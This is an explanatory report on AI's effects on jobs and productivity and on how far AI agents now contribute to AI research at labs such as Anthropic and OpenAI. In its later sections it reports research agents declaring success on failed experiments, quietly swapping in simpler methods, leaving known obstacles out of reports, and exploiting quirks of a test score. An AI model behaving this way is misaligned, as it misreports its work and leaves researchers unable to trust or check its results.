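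Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human work required at later stages. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output at one stage and the human effort needed at the next, so extra code is a poor substitute for the work of reviewing and releasing it. If the same figure applied to the lawyer whose AI does nine tenths of each lease ten times faster, her output would rise about 6 times, and it could not rise more than about 22 times however fast the AI became. An estimate from software may not hold for law, but it is direct evidence that such bottlenecks exist in practice.

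They also looked at four software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. Releases of new apps increased from mid-2025, though only slightly in some stores. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the stores, and more of the new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. The available figures don't show whether many of the extra apps are poor or users haven't found them yet.

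The study covers public code, so it misses most of the software companies write for themselves. A company that used AI to fix a thousand bugs in its payroll system would add nothing to the app stores. Most of the developers also adopted their tools in 2025, before the strongest agents existed. The result is good evidence of a bottleneck in 2025, but the software company's switch to AI reviewers suggests the bottleneck may move.

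A different method produces a much smaller figure for code itself. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions in over 30 million commits. They estimate that AI writes 29 per cent of Python functions in the United States, and that this has increased programmers' online contributions by 3.6 per cent. AI could write this much code and add little to the total if it mostly writes what programmers would have written anyway.

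### Young workers in exposed jobs

Higher output per programmer could reduce employment, or increase it if customers want much more software. The best-known evidence on this comes from payroll data. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analysed the payroll company ADP's monthly records of 3.5 to 5 million US employees up to June 2026. It divided occupations into five groups ranked by exposure, an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could take on or speed up.

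Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 11 per cent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by 10 per cent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other three groups. This shortfall had been 15 per cent in July 2025. Workers over 30 had no comparable gap.

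The number of young people in AI-exposed jobs fell because employers hired fewer of them. Those already in these jobs did not leave or lose them unusually often. Basic salaries barely changed, but the records leave out bonuses and shares.

The fall also depended on how people used AI. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. Employment growth for young workers was weaker in occupations where users handed over a larger share of tasks. It was not weaker in occupations with a larger share of joint work, where employment growth for workers over 40 was slightly stronger. This pattern is consistent with AI substituting for beginners and complementing experienced staff, perhaps because it has learned what textbooks teach more fully than what people learn on the job.

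### Other explanations for the gap

Exposed jobs differ from other jobs in many ways besides exposure. For example, they are more often done by graduates and from home. Interest rates, schooling and hiring habits also changed around the time ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some of these explanations by comparing occupations that were alike on the factor being tested.

| What the comparison holds constant | Employment of workers aged 22–25, most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed |
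|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, dispute the AI explanation. One alternative is the rise in US interest rates, which began in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Expensive borrowing makes firms hire less. But the jobs most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI, so controlling for that sensitivity changes almost nothing. The gap also kept widening after rates had peaked. The test is imperfect because the measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, and rising rates may affect software firms differently.

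An ordinary hiring slump is harder to rule out. When firms stop recruiting but keep their staff, people looking for a first job suffer most. To account for this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared different jobs within the same firm in the same month, so that a firm-wide hiring freeze would affect all the jobs compared. Young workers in exposed jobs still tended to do worse, but the size and precision of the estimate depended on which firms they included and how they processed the data.

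Of the three factors, education makes the largest difference. Holding the share of graduates constant halves the gap, and with all three factors held constant, the 95 per cent interval runs from a fall of about 19 points to a rise of 3. If students learned less during lockdown, employers might avoid hiring them whatever AI can do. Conversable Economist's *The Job Market for Recent College Graduates* (2026) lists this as one of three main hypotheses, alongside AI and remote work. But AI may affect graduates' jobs because it is good at what universities teach, in which case holding education constant removes part of AI's real effect. Among jobs that few graduates do, those more exposed to AI also lost young workers relative to similar, less exposed jobs, so lockdown schooling can't be the whole explanation.

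No explanation fits the timing of the decline well. Employment in the most exposed jobs rose sharply during the pandemic relative to the least exposed, returned to about its earlier level by November 2022, and then fell to about 17 points below it. A simple return to normal would have stopped at the earlier level, so something else must have pushed employment lower. But the decline was already under way when ChatGPT came out, so its starting date is poor evidence for AI. In February 2026 the same researchers published a follow-up on interest rates. According to 6abc's *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?*, they widened the range of dates when AI's effect might have begun, from 2022 to as late as 2024. If it did begin in 2024, something else must have caused the gap that opened before then.

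The payroll data may also overstate the national gap between the most and least exposed jobs. In the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, that gap was 2.2 percentage points from 2022 to 2024, with an interval that included zero, compared with 13.2 points in the payroll data. The two sources closely match for professional services, information and finance, where the gap exceeds 20 points in both, but differ for education, health and public administration. ADP's sample overrepresents larger firms, and some young people may have found work at small firms outside the sample.

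### Remote work

Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that researchers have mistaken an effect of remote work for an effect of AI. Beginners need more supervision than experienced staff, and supervision is harder at a distance, so a firm whose managers work from home may prefer to hire experienced people. The two effects are easy to confuse because jobs that people can do on a computer at home also tend to be ones a language model can help with.

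Lambert and Schindler found that the fall in the share of beginners among new hires was more closely linked to remote work than to AI, using records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025 (University of Warwick, *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring*). The economist David Deming finds the timing persuasive, since the share began to fall in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT (Forked Lightning, *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*). A New York Fed analysis also linked young graduates' unemployment to jobs that people can do remotely and found that AI didn't explain the rise (OPB, *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, 2026).

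Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis on the payroll records as closely as they could, and still found that AI exposure predicted a fall in the hiring of young workers. The results may differ because Lambert and Schindler take careers from online professional profiles and classify jobs by seniority, while the payroll records give each worker's age. A 40-year-old who changes profession counts as junior in Lambert and Schindler's study but not as young in the payroll study.

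Jobs that people can't do from home help separate the effect of AI from that of remote work. Bank tellers, receptionists and filing clerks have to be at work, but much of what they do is exposed to AI. Among such jobs, too, employment of young workers grew more slowly where exposure was higher. Remote work alone can't easily explain that, though it may explain part of the decline in other jobs. The two causes may also reinforce each other, because a firm that puts all its work into shared files and written messages for remote staff also makes that work easier for AI to do.

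### Comparing users with non-users

Exposure measures what AI could do in an occupation, but a firm in an exposed industry may not use AI at all. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard avoided this problem by asking people in Denmark about their actual use. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes their survey of about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations, in late 2023 and 2024. They linked the answers to official records of who worked where and what they earned. They compared people in similar jobs in the same country, so a rise in interest rates or a national slump should have affected users and non-users alike. Many employers encouraged chatbot use, but Humlum and Vestergaard found little effect on earnings or employment.

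The Danish and American results conflict less than they appear to. Humlum and Vestergaard studied workers of all ages, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found no widespread job losses across all ages. The Danish surveys ended in 2024, before firms had capable agents. Comparing current AI users with non-users would also make it hard to detect a firm that hires fewer beginners because it expects better AI next year.

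Freelance markets respond faster than regular employment because clients don't have to dismiss anyone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research finding that writing jobs on one online platform fell by 2 per cent, and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 per cent, within four months of ChatGPT's release. Elsewhere, demand for freelance machine-learning programmers rose by 24 per cent. Writers who lose work are unlikely to get the new programming work.

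### The economy as a whole

Employment in ADP's sample grew by about 6 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The large gap for young workers hardly affects these totals because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57 per cent of them started out in the more exposed jobs. Their shortfall therefore comes to no more than about 1.2 per cent of all jobs in the sample.

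Hours and pay also do not show a general fall in demand for workers exposed to AI. Dominski and Lee compared the first half of 2026 with the first half of 2023 in an update of *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025). They found that greater exposure was associated with about 12 more minutes of work a week and about 2 per cent higher real hourly earnings, though the earnings result is their least robust finding.

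The job market for new graduates is weak. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites New York Fed figures for the second quarter of 2026 that put unemployment among recent US graduates at 5.6 per cent and underemployment at 42 per cent. But the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* points out that unemployment has also risen among young workers without degrees, whose jobs are less exposed to AI. It takes this as a sign that AI is not the main cause. This may be true of the overall weakness, but AI could still have added to it in particular occupations.

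AI's effect is even harder to detect in productivity statistics for the whole economy. Bick and colleagues estimate that generative AI assisted with between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of US work hours in 2024, and most studies that Demirer and colleagues cite find that it raises productivity on particular tasks by 15 to 50 per cent. Multiplying the two ranges gives a gain in national output of between less than 0.1 and about 1.8 per cent, before any loss to bottlenecks. The 1.4 per cent gain that the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect over three years is less than half a percentage point a year. Productivity growth often varies by more than that from one year to the next for unrelated reasons, so a single year's figure would reveal little about AI.

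A ceiling like the one on the lawyer's output also applies to the whole economy. Demirer and colleagues cite a formula from the economist Charles Jones under which output would rise by at most 5.3 per cent if AI did all the work in an activity that made up 5 per cent of the economy. AI would therefore have to take over work well beyond software to have a large effect on the national economy.

### Which kinds of substitution remain possible

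The figures up to mid-2026 show that AI had not replaced most experts. If it had, employment of experienced workers in exposed jobs would have fallen, but among those aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups it grew by about 10 per cent. This doesn't refute Shumer's forecast, which is mostly about the next few years. AI may still have taken over some of these workers' tasks, as the case of the radiologists illustrates.

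The evidence better fits a narrower claim, that AI has begun to substitute for beginners in jobs where people hand it whole tasks. This claim is supported by the widening gap, the link to handed-over tasks and the pattern among jobs that can't be done from home. But the effect could be much smaller than 19 per cent, because the estimate halves when education is held constant and the decline began before ChatGPT. The economist Jed Kolko, quoted by 6abc, calls the research "collectively inconclusive". That is a fair description of the evidence on the cause, but the gap in the payroll data is large and has kept growing.

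These studies could hardly have detected substitution by the newest agents. The developers studied by Demirer and colleagues had adopted their tools by December 2025, and the payroll records end in June 2026, three months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Employment also reacts slowly when firms adjust by hiring less. Suppose that in January 2026 a firm found that agents could do all of its junior analysts' work, and stopped replacing those who left. If 15 per cent leave each year, it would still have employed about 92 of every 100 at the end of June, even though it no longer needed any of them. Dismissals of experienced staff in exposed jobs would reveal substitution sooner, but up to June 2026 Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign that the gap was due to departures rather than reduced hiring.

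## What do AI systems contribute to building their successors?

Payroll records and app store data can't yet show what the newest agents do, but the companies that make the agents also use them and publish some figures. However, almost all the evidence comes from these companies. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes their releases as patchy and voluntary, and finds the existing evidence insufficient to measure how far AI research has been automated.

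### The steps of making a model

A language model's training has two main stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In post-training, it learns to follow instructions and solve problems, often through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Much of a laboratory's research consists of looking for changes that might improve one of these stages and testing them on a small scale before using them in a full-sized run.

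Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn faster if it were trained on easier texts first. Somebody has to decide whether the idea deserves scarce compute, design a small experiment, and write code that sorts the texts by difficulty. Then somebody has to launch the training run, monitor it for faults, work out whether the result is real, and persuade colleagues to use the change in the next model.

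OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sorts such work into six phases, using a scheme from Epoch AI. A November update with the same title estimates how often agents complete tasks without human help. Some of the success rates below come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, and another comes from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT.

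| Phase | In the example | Who does it in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Giving the idea staff and compute | People. Planning was a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents wrote |
| Design | Working out the idea and the experiment | Mostly people, sometimes in discussion with an agent |
| Build | Writing the code and preparing the data | Agents write most of Anthropic's code. OpenAI's complete 43% of research infrastructure tasks alone, but only 29% of those that involve building environments for training and testing |
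| Run | Launching and watching the training run | Agents complete 79% of monitoring tasks alone, but only 35% of launches |
| Analyse | Working out whether the result is real | Agents complete 58% of tasks alone |
| Communicate | Reporting the result to colleagues | Agents complete 69% of tasks alone |

The percentages cover only the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, so they don't show how much of each phase AI does. They also don't form a simple ranking from easy to hard. Agents had a success rate of just 25 per cent when writing code for the systems that run finished models, although coding is supposed to be what they do best. Part of the reason may be that this code has to work with a company's own unusual machines and software.

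Agents have replaced colleagues in at least one small part of the process. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main channels for technical questions also declined, and OpenAI doesn't think the questions moved to another channel staffed by people.

### Writing the code

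By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared programs. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic considers 80 per cent a conservative estimate, because its records leave out some of Claude's work and some of the remaining code came from other automatic tools.

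AI can write a high share of a company's code without saving much work. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code. Most coding tools then were autocomplete, which saved typing but left most of the thinking to the programmer. Claude now writes whole changes from a description of the goal, so each line counted in Anthropic's figure replaces more human labour.

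The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because the measure counts lines of code regardless of quality. The overstatement could be large, since the GitHub developers whom Demirer and colleagues studied increased their lines of code far more than their releases.

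Thomas Kwa of METR argues in the organisation's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold increase still implies that coding agents more than double what an individual Anthropic researcher achieves. The size of the gain depends on how much of the work's value comes from code. In a simplified calculation using the Cobb-Douglas case from the lawyer's example, eight times as much code, with nothing else changed, multiplies output by 8^a, where a is code's share of the value. If that share is a third, output exactly doubles. If it is half, output grows to 2.8 times its original level, and if it is a tenth, to 1.2 times. The calculation also assumes that the new lines are as useful as the old ones.

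Work that wouldn't be done without AI may be less useful than other work, since engineers do the most valuable work first. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. But Anthropic gives this as an example of work that wouldn't have happened without Claude, which suggests that the company didn't consider the fixes worth four years of an engineer's time. Counting them as four years of saved labour would therefore exaggerate the benefit.

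The quality of AI-written code is harder to establish than the quantity. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though not all agree. METR found in March that open-source maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI agents' SWE-bench Verified solutions that passed the automated tests. Anthropic's merged code has met a higher standard than passing such tests, because the company accepted it for real use.

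An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed code change before Anthropic merges it. In a retrospective test, it would have caught about a third of the bugs that expert engineers had missed and that caused past failures of the claude.ai website. That is useful, but the figure doesn't show how many false alarms the reviewer raises. The reviewer may also miss the kinds of mistakes that other Claude models make.

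### Running experiments

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same test, which is to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible without changing what the code computes. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

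Anthropic warns against treating the figure of 52 as the speed-up to expect in real training. The result depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and engineers have already removed most of the waste from a laboratory's main training programs. The rise from 3 to 52 is better evidence than the final figure alone, because every model started from the same code. It shows that Claude has become far better than most people at this kind of optimisation, in which a computer can check each attempt within minutes.

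AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses Google's Gemini models to propose changes to a program, tests each version automatically and builds on the best ones. It made one important calculation in Gemini's training 23 per cent faster, which shortened the training as a whole by 1 per cent. The overall gain was small because the calculation took up only a small part of the total time. Even so, Gemini had helped to reduce the computing needed to train Gemini, and 1 per cent of a large training run is a lot of computing.

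Anthropic also gave agents a research problem with no known method, which was whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. The score measured how far a method closed the gap between two results:

share of gap closed = (method's result − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the weak supervisor's own performance, and the ceiling is the strong model's performance when it learns from correct answers. If the floor were 60 per cent and the ceiling 80, a method that reached 70 would close half the gap. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the actual gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined working time, using about $18,000 of compute, or about $22.50 an hour.

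This result is more impressive than the optimisation test because the agents designed every experiment themselves. But they had perhaps ten times as many working hours as the two people, and humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method also didn't transfer cleanly to the much larger models that Anthropic sells. A method can succeed by exploiting peculiarities of the small models and the test, and an agent is more likely to find such a method when it makes hundreds of attempts against one score. A scientist would therefore want to see the method work elsewhere before adopting it.

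At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. The company notes that its compute has also grown considerably since 2025, so some of the increase would probably have happened without agents.

### Choosing what to try next

Researchers need to choose the right experiments as well as run them well. To test Claude's judgement, Anthropic reviewed real sessions in which its researchers had used Claude Code to investigate an open question, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unproductive detour. It gave various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked them to propose a next step. Another Claude model, which was given the session's outcome, judged whether each proposal was better than what the researcher had done.

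Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, beat the researcher in 51 per cent of these cases, and Mythos Preview did so in 64 per cent in April 2026. Anthropic had chosen moments when the researcher went astray, so almost any sensible alternative had a good chance of winning. In the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's move had been strong, the models' proposals won only about 20 per cent of the time.

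Suppose every decision were one of these two types. Claude's proposal would then be better more than half the time only if researchers made weak moves more than about two thirds of the time (0.64 × 0.68 + 0.20 × 0.32 ≈ 0.5). Anthropic doesn't report how common weak moves are, but its researchers presumably make them less often than that. The April model was therefore probably worse than the researchers at choosing the next step overall, though it could be useful as a second opinion when someone was stuck.

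The improvement from 51 to 64 per cent is more encouraging for Claude, because all the models were tested on the same 129 moments. But with so few cases, each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points. The judge is itself a Claude model and may favour the kind of proposal Claude makes.

People still mainly decide which ideas should go into a new model. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI asked its researchers where the central ideas behind its recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the pre-training researchers credited all of the ideas to people, with models helping to carry them out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea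 was his own but started to work well only after Codex suggested a change.

For both models, the post-training and safety researchers still credited people with every idea they named. People may remember their own contributions better than a chatbot's, so these accounts could understate what the models did. But the accounts fit the records of agent use, in which planning makes up very little of what agents write. Some OpenAI researchers also complained that agents lacked "research taste", the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, but one had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

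Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, introduced in September 2026, is meant to measure who is in charge of the work as well as who carries it out. By this measure, Claude "led" less than 1 per cent of the company's AI research and development in February and 26 per cent in August, under human supervision. Claude models made the ratings, so the index depends on how they distinguish leading a piece of work from helping with it. A researcher could set the question and approve the conclusion while Claude "led" everything in between, so the 26 per cent figure is compatible with people supplying nearly all the important ideas.

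### OpenAI's milestones

In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI's data from real use suggest that its agents still need a good deal of human help. From March to October, the share of tasks that agents completed alone rose from 23 to 46 per cent for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for work of four to eight hours. In the six months to July, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI warns that some of the gain may come from researchers learning which tasks agents do well, rather than from better models.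 Researchers might also have started to delegate harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement.

Researchers are using far more agents than before. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. By October, they averaged 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per calendar day. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. For example, an agent that spends all night on a hopeless approach adds a full workday to the count.

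*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computers, instead of labour. That share should rise if AI substitutes for researchers. OpenAI's median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, at the prices customers pay, compared with $600 in mid-August. The October rate would come to $600,000 over 250 working days, although the real cost to OpenAI is presumably lower. This spending suggests that the company finds agents valuable, but it could also be a trial that OpenAI later scales back.

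OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its set of safety rules, includes a separate measure of AI's contribution to AI research. In the 2025 version, a model reaches the High level for self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. The Critical level requires either fully automated AI research or several months of progress at about five times the 2024 rate.

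In July 2026, OpenAI said that none of its GPT-5.6 models had reached its High threshold for self-improvement. On 17 November it published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report on two new models. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the card as calling GPT-6.2 Astra the company's "first externally released model" to meet the threshold. The word "externally" leaves open whether an unreleased model met it earlier. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) also reported the rating and noted that the other new model, GPT-6.2 Sol, fell below the threshold.

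The card lists five tests. In two, used for an initial stage, the model has to find out why real OpenAI experiments failed and write faster programs for an OpenAI chip. In the other three, it has to train a small language model more quickly, improve an existing model through further training, and compete on machine-learning problems with known solutions. These test engineering and optimising a fixed score, which earlier results had already shown to be AI's strengths. thezvi doubts that the tests give a full picture, but thinks they are good enough when combined with the experience of people who use the model at OpenAI.

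Some of that experience was reported in a survey that closely follows the definition of High. Of 28 researchers, 27 said they would rather work with OpenAI's newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. That strongly supports the rating, although the respondents work for the company that makes the model. Their preference also doesn't measure output, since some people might prefer an assistant that is always available even if a human engineer would do better work.

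### Tests by outsiders

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could carry out research independently. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 questions from unpublished research for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so the models couldn't have learned the answers from that research in training. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the resulting studies. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the cases with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

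Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and researchers may be unusually strict when judging rival answers to their own question. Newer models might also do better. But the model's engineering succeeded while its research was rejected, which matches what the companies report about their own agents, and these judges had no reason to favor the model.

Trehan and Chopra (2026) describe in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* how attempts to automate research go wrong. They built a chain of six AI agents, each handling a stage of research, and had it attempt four machine-learning papers. Three attempts failed while the agents were building or evaluating the method. The fourth led to a paper accepted by Agents4Science, an experimental conference that required an AI as first author.

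Some of the agents' mistakes came from ordinary technical limits, such as falling back on familiar methods from their training data and losing track of earlier decisions during long projects. Other mistakes would be more dangerous in a laboratory. When a planned method proved difficult, the agents drifted towards a simpler one that no longer tested the original idea. They also declared success when an experiment had plainly failed. Someone who read only the final report could believe that an idea worked when nobody had tested it.

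The agents in that study were much weaker than today's, but false success remains a problem. OpenAI's researchers reported in November that work that looked finished could contain mistakes that took a lot of human effort to correct. According to thezvi, the GPT-6.2 system card says the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports. If agents run more experiments but describe them less honestly, researchers will have to use some of the time they save to check the agents' work.

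Another outsider objects to the larger claim about self-improvement. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, told Live Science for *Could AI ever build itself?* that the idea of AI generating better and better AIs by itself was "nonsense", because a system would also have to improve its own training and hardware and test itself thoroughly in the real world. The article describes one experiment in which a system called A-Evolve-Training slightly improved a 30-billion-parameter language model over four rounds by trying different training methods. Bentley gives good reason to doubt full automation, which none of the laboratories claims to have reached, but his objection doesn't contradict the evidence that AI does a large part of the coding and monitoring while people run the laboratory.

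### Why staff probably overestimate the gain

Anthropic polled 130 of its research employees in March 2026, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Self-reported estimates of this multiple, called uplift, had risen to about 12 by autumn. Anthropic thinks the true uplift in March was somewhat below four, partly because of earlier research by METR.

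In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers, who worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI use on each task. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, although the programmers had expected it to cut the time they needed by 24 per cent and believed afterwards that it had cut it by 20 per cent.

In the trial, a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, and programmers typically believed it had taken 80. They overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, their real uplift in March would have been about 2.7 instead of 4. The size of the error may be different with today's tools, but the trial shows that experienced people can be wrong even about whether AI makes them faster or slower. Waiting for an agent takes less effort than writing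 code, which may make the time seem shorter.

METR started a second trial later in 2025 and reported in February 2026 that the slowdown had probably disappeared. Programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4 per cent less, though both margins of error included no effect. Many programmers kept some tasks out of the experiment because they were unwilling to do them without AI. These were probably the tasks on which AI helped most, so the trial likely underestimated the benefit. Such trials become harder to run as AI becomes more useful, because fewer people agree to work without it.

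Amy Deng of METR also analysed 5,305 Claude Code sessions by METR's technical staff. She treats the resulting estimate of the productivity gain as an upper limit, because people give agents the tasks that agents do best, and some tasks that they would otherwise have skipped. If Claude does in ten minutes a job that would have taken a researcher five hours, the researcher has saved that time only if she would have done the job anyway. Anthropic tried to avoid this problem in its poll by asking about projects that staff would have worked on regardless, but respondents may have counted other projects too.

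OpenAI asked 101 people in its research organisation what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and their answers imply a much lower uplift. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount. If a team's output is proportional to its size, the remaining 60 per cent with agents would produce as much as the whole team without them, an uplift of 1/0.6, or about 1.7. Staff who believed that agents made everyone four times as productive should have been willing to give up 75 per cent of the team. The two surveys covered different companies and models, and people may be reluctant to give up colleagues even hypothetically. Still, estimates of uplift evidently depend a great deal on how a company asks the question.

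Surveys can also understate what AI can do. In February 2026, Anthropic used one as part of its argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR reviewed the argument and concluded that the survey was weak evidence because of its small sample, its framing, and how hard it is for people to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

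Even an accurate measure of how much AI speeds up individual researchers would overstate how much it speeds up a laboratory, because researchers still have to wait for compute to run experiments and for approval of their ideas. Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026) describes METR's later company-wide estimate for Anthropic as a rough doubling of pace, which is far below the speedups individual researchers report for themselves.

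## Has AI's contribution made AI progress faster?

METR's rough doubling is an estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving, not how fast its researchers work. It comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR first estimated how much faster the models had improved since October 2025 than in the year and a half before. It then judged how much of the speed-up was due to AI. The evidence that improvement sped up is stronger than the evidence for how much AI contributed to it.

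### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed staff about 15 times and reviewed internal records. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

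thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces METR's list of what it saw. It includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, the compute used in different areas of training, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, headcount, spending on AI agents and staff surveys. METR also saw records that credited particular advances to particular people. Together these cover most of the things that could make a laboratory faster, so METR was in a much better position than outsiders to tell them apart.

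METR still depended on Anthropic for nearly everything. The two Anthropic researchers who worked most closely with METR also collected data and did some of the analysis. Anthropic turned down a small number of requests, and the interviews left out the most sensitive topics. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. METR therefore had to rely on Anthropic's scores for them.

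### How much faster the scores rose

METR measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

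The interval understates the uncertainty. According to Brinsa, it allows for error in each model's score but not for METR's choice of which models to include. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

That assumption matters because the index has no natural unit. Suppose three successive models, released a year apart, score 100, 110 and 130. The second gain is twice the first only if a point represents the same amount of improvement at the top of the scale as lower down. If the hardest tasks are in fact close together in difficulty, a small improvement lets a model pass many of them at once, and the second gain is smaller than it looks. The models stay in the same order, but the acceleration can shrink to almost nothing.

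METR's overall estimate is therefore less precise than its statistical one. Most of the staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. Some of the team disagreed. Anthropic did not let METR publish some of the evidence behind this estimate.

METR got a lower figure, 1.4, when it included models from every developer. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors. METR also acknowledges that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic had been moving at three quarters of the industry's pace and then sped up to 1.4 times the industry's earlier pace, its ratio would be about 1.9, and part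 of that acceleration would be Anthropic catching up.

### The models the public never saw

METR's estimate depends partly on three models that Anthropic had trained but not released, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August to September, and Model 4 in September to October. METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, so that unreleased models would count.

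thezvi notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there was one large jump, at Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, and that progress then continued at its old rate. A single jump and a lasting increase in pace look alike for a few months, but after a single jump the monthly gains return to normal.

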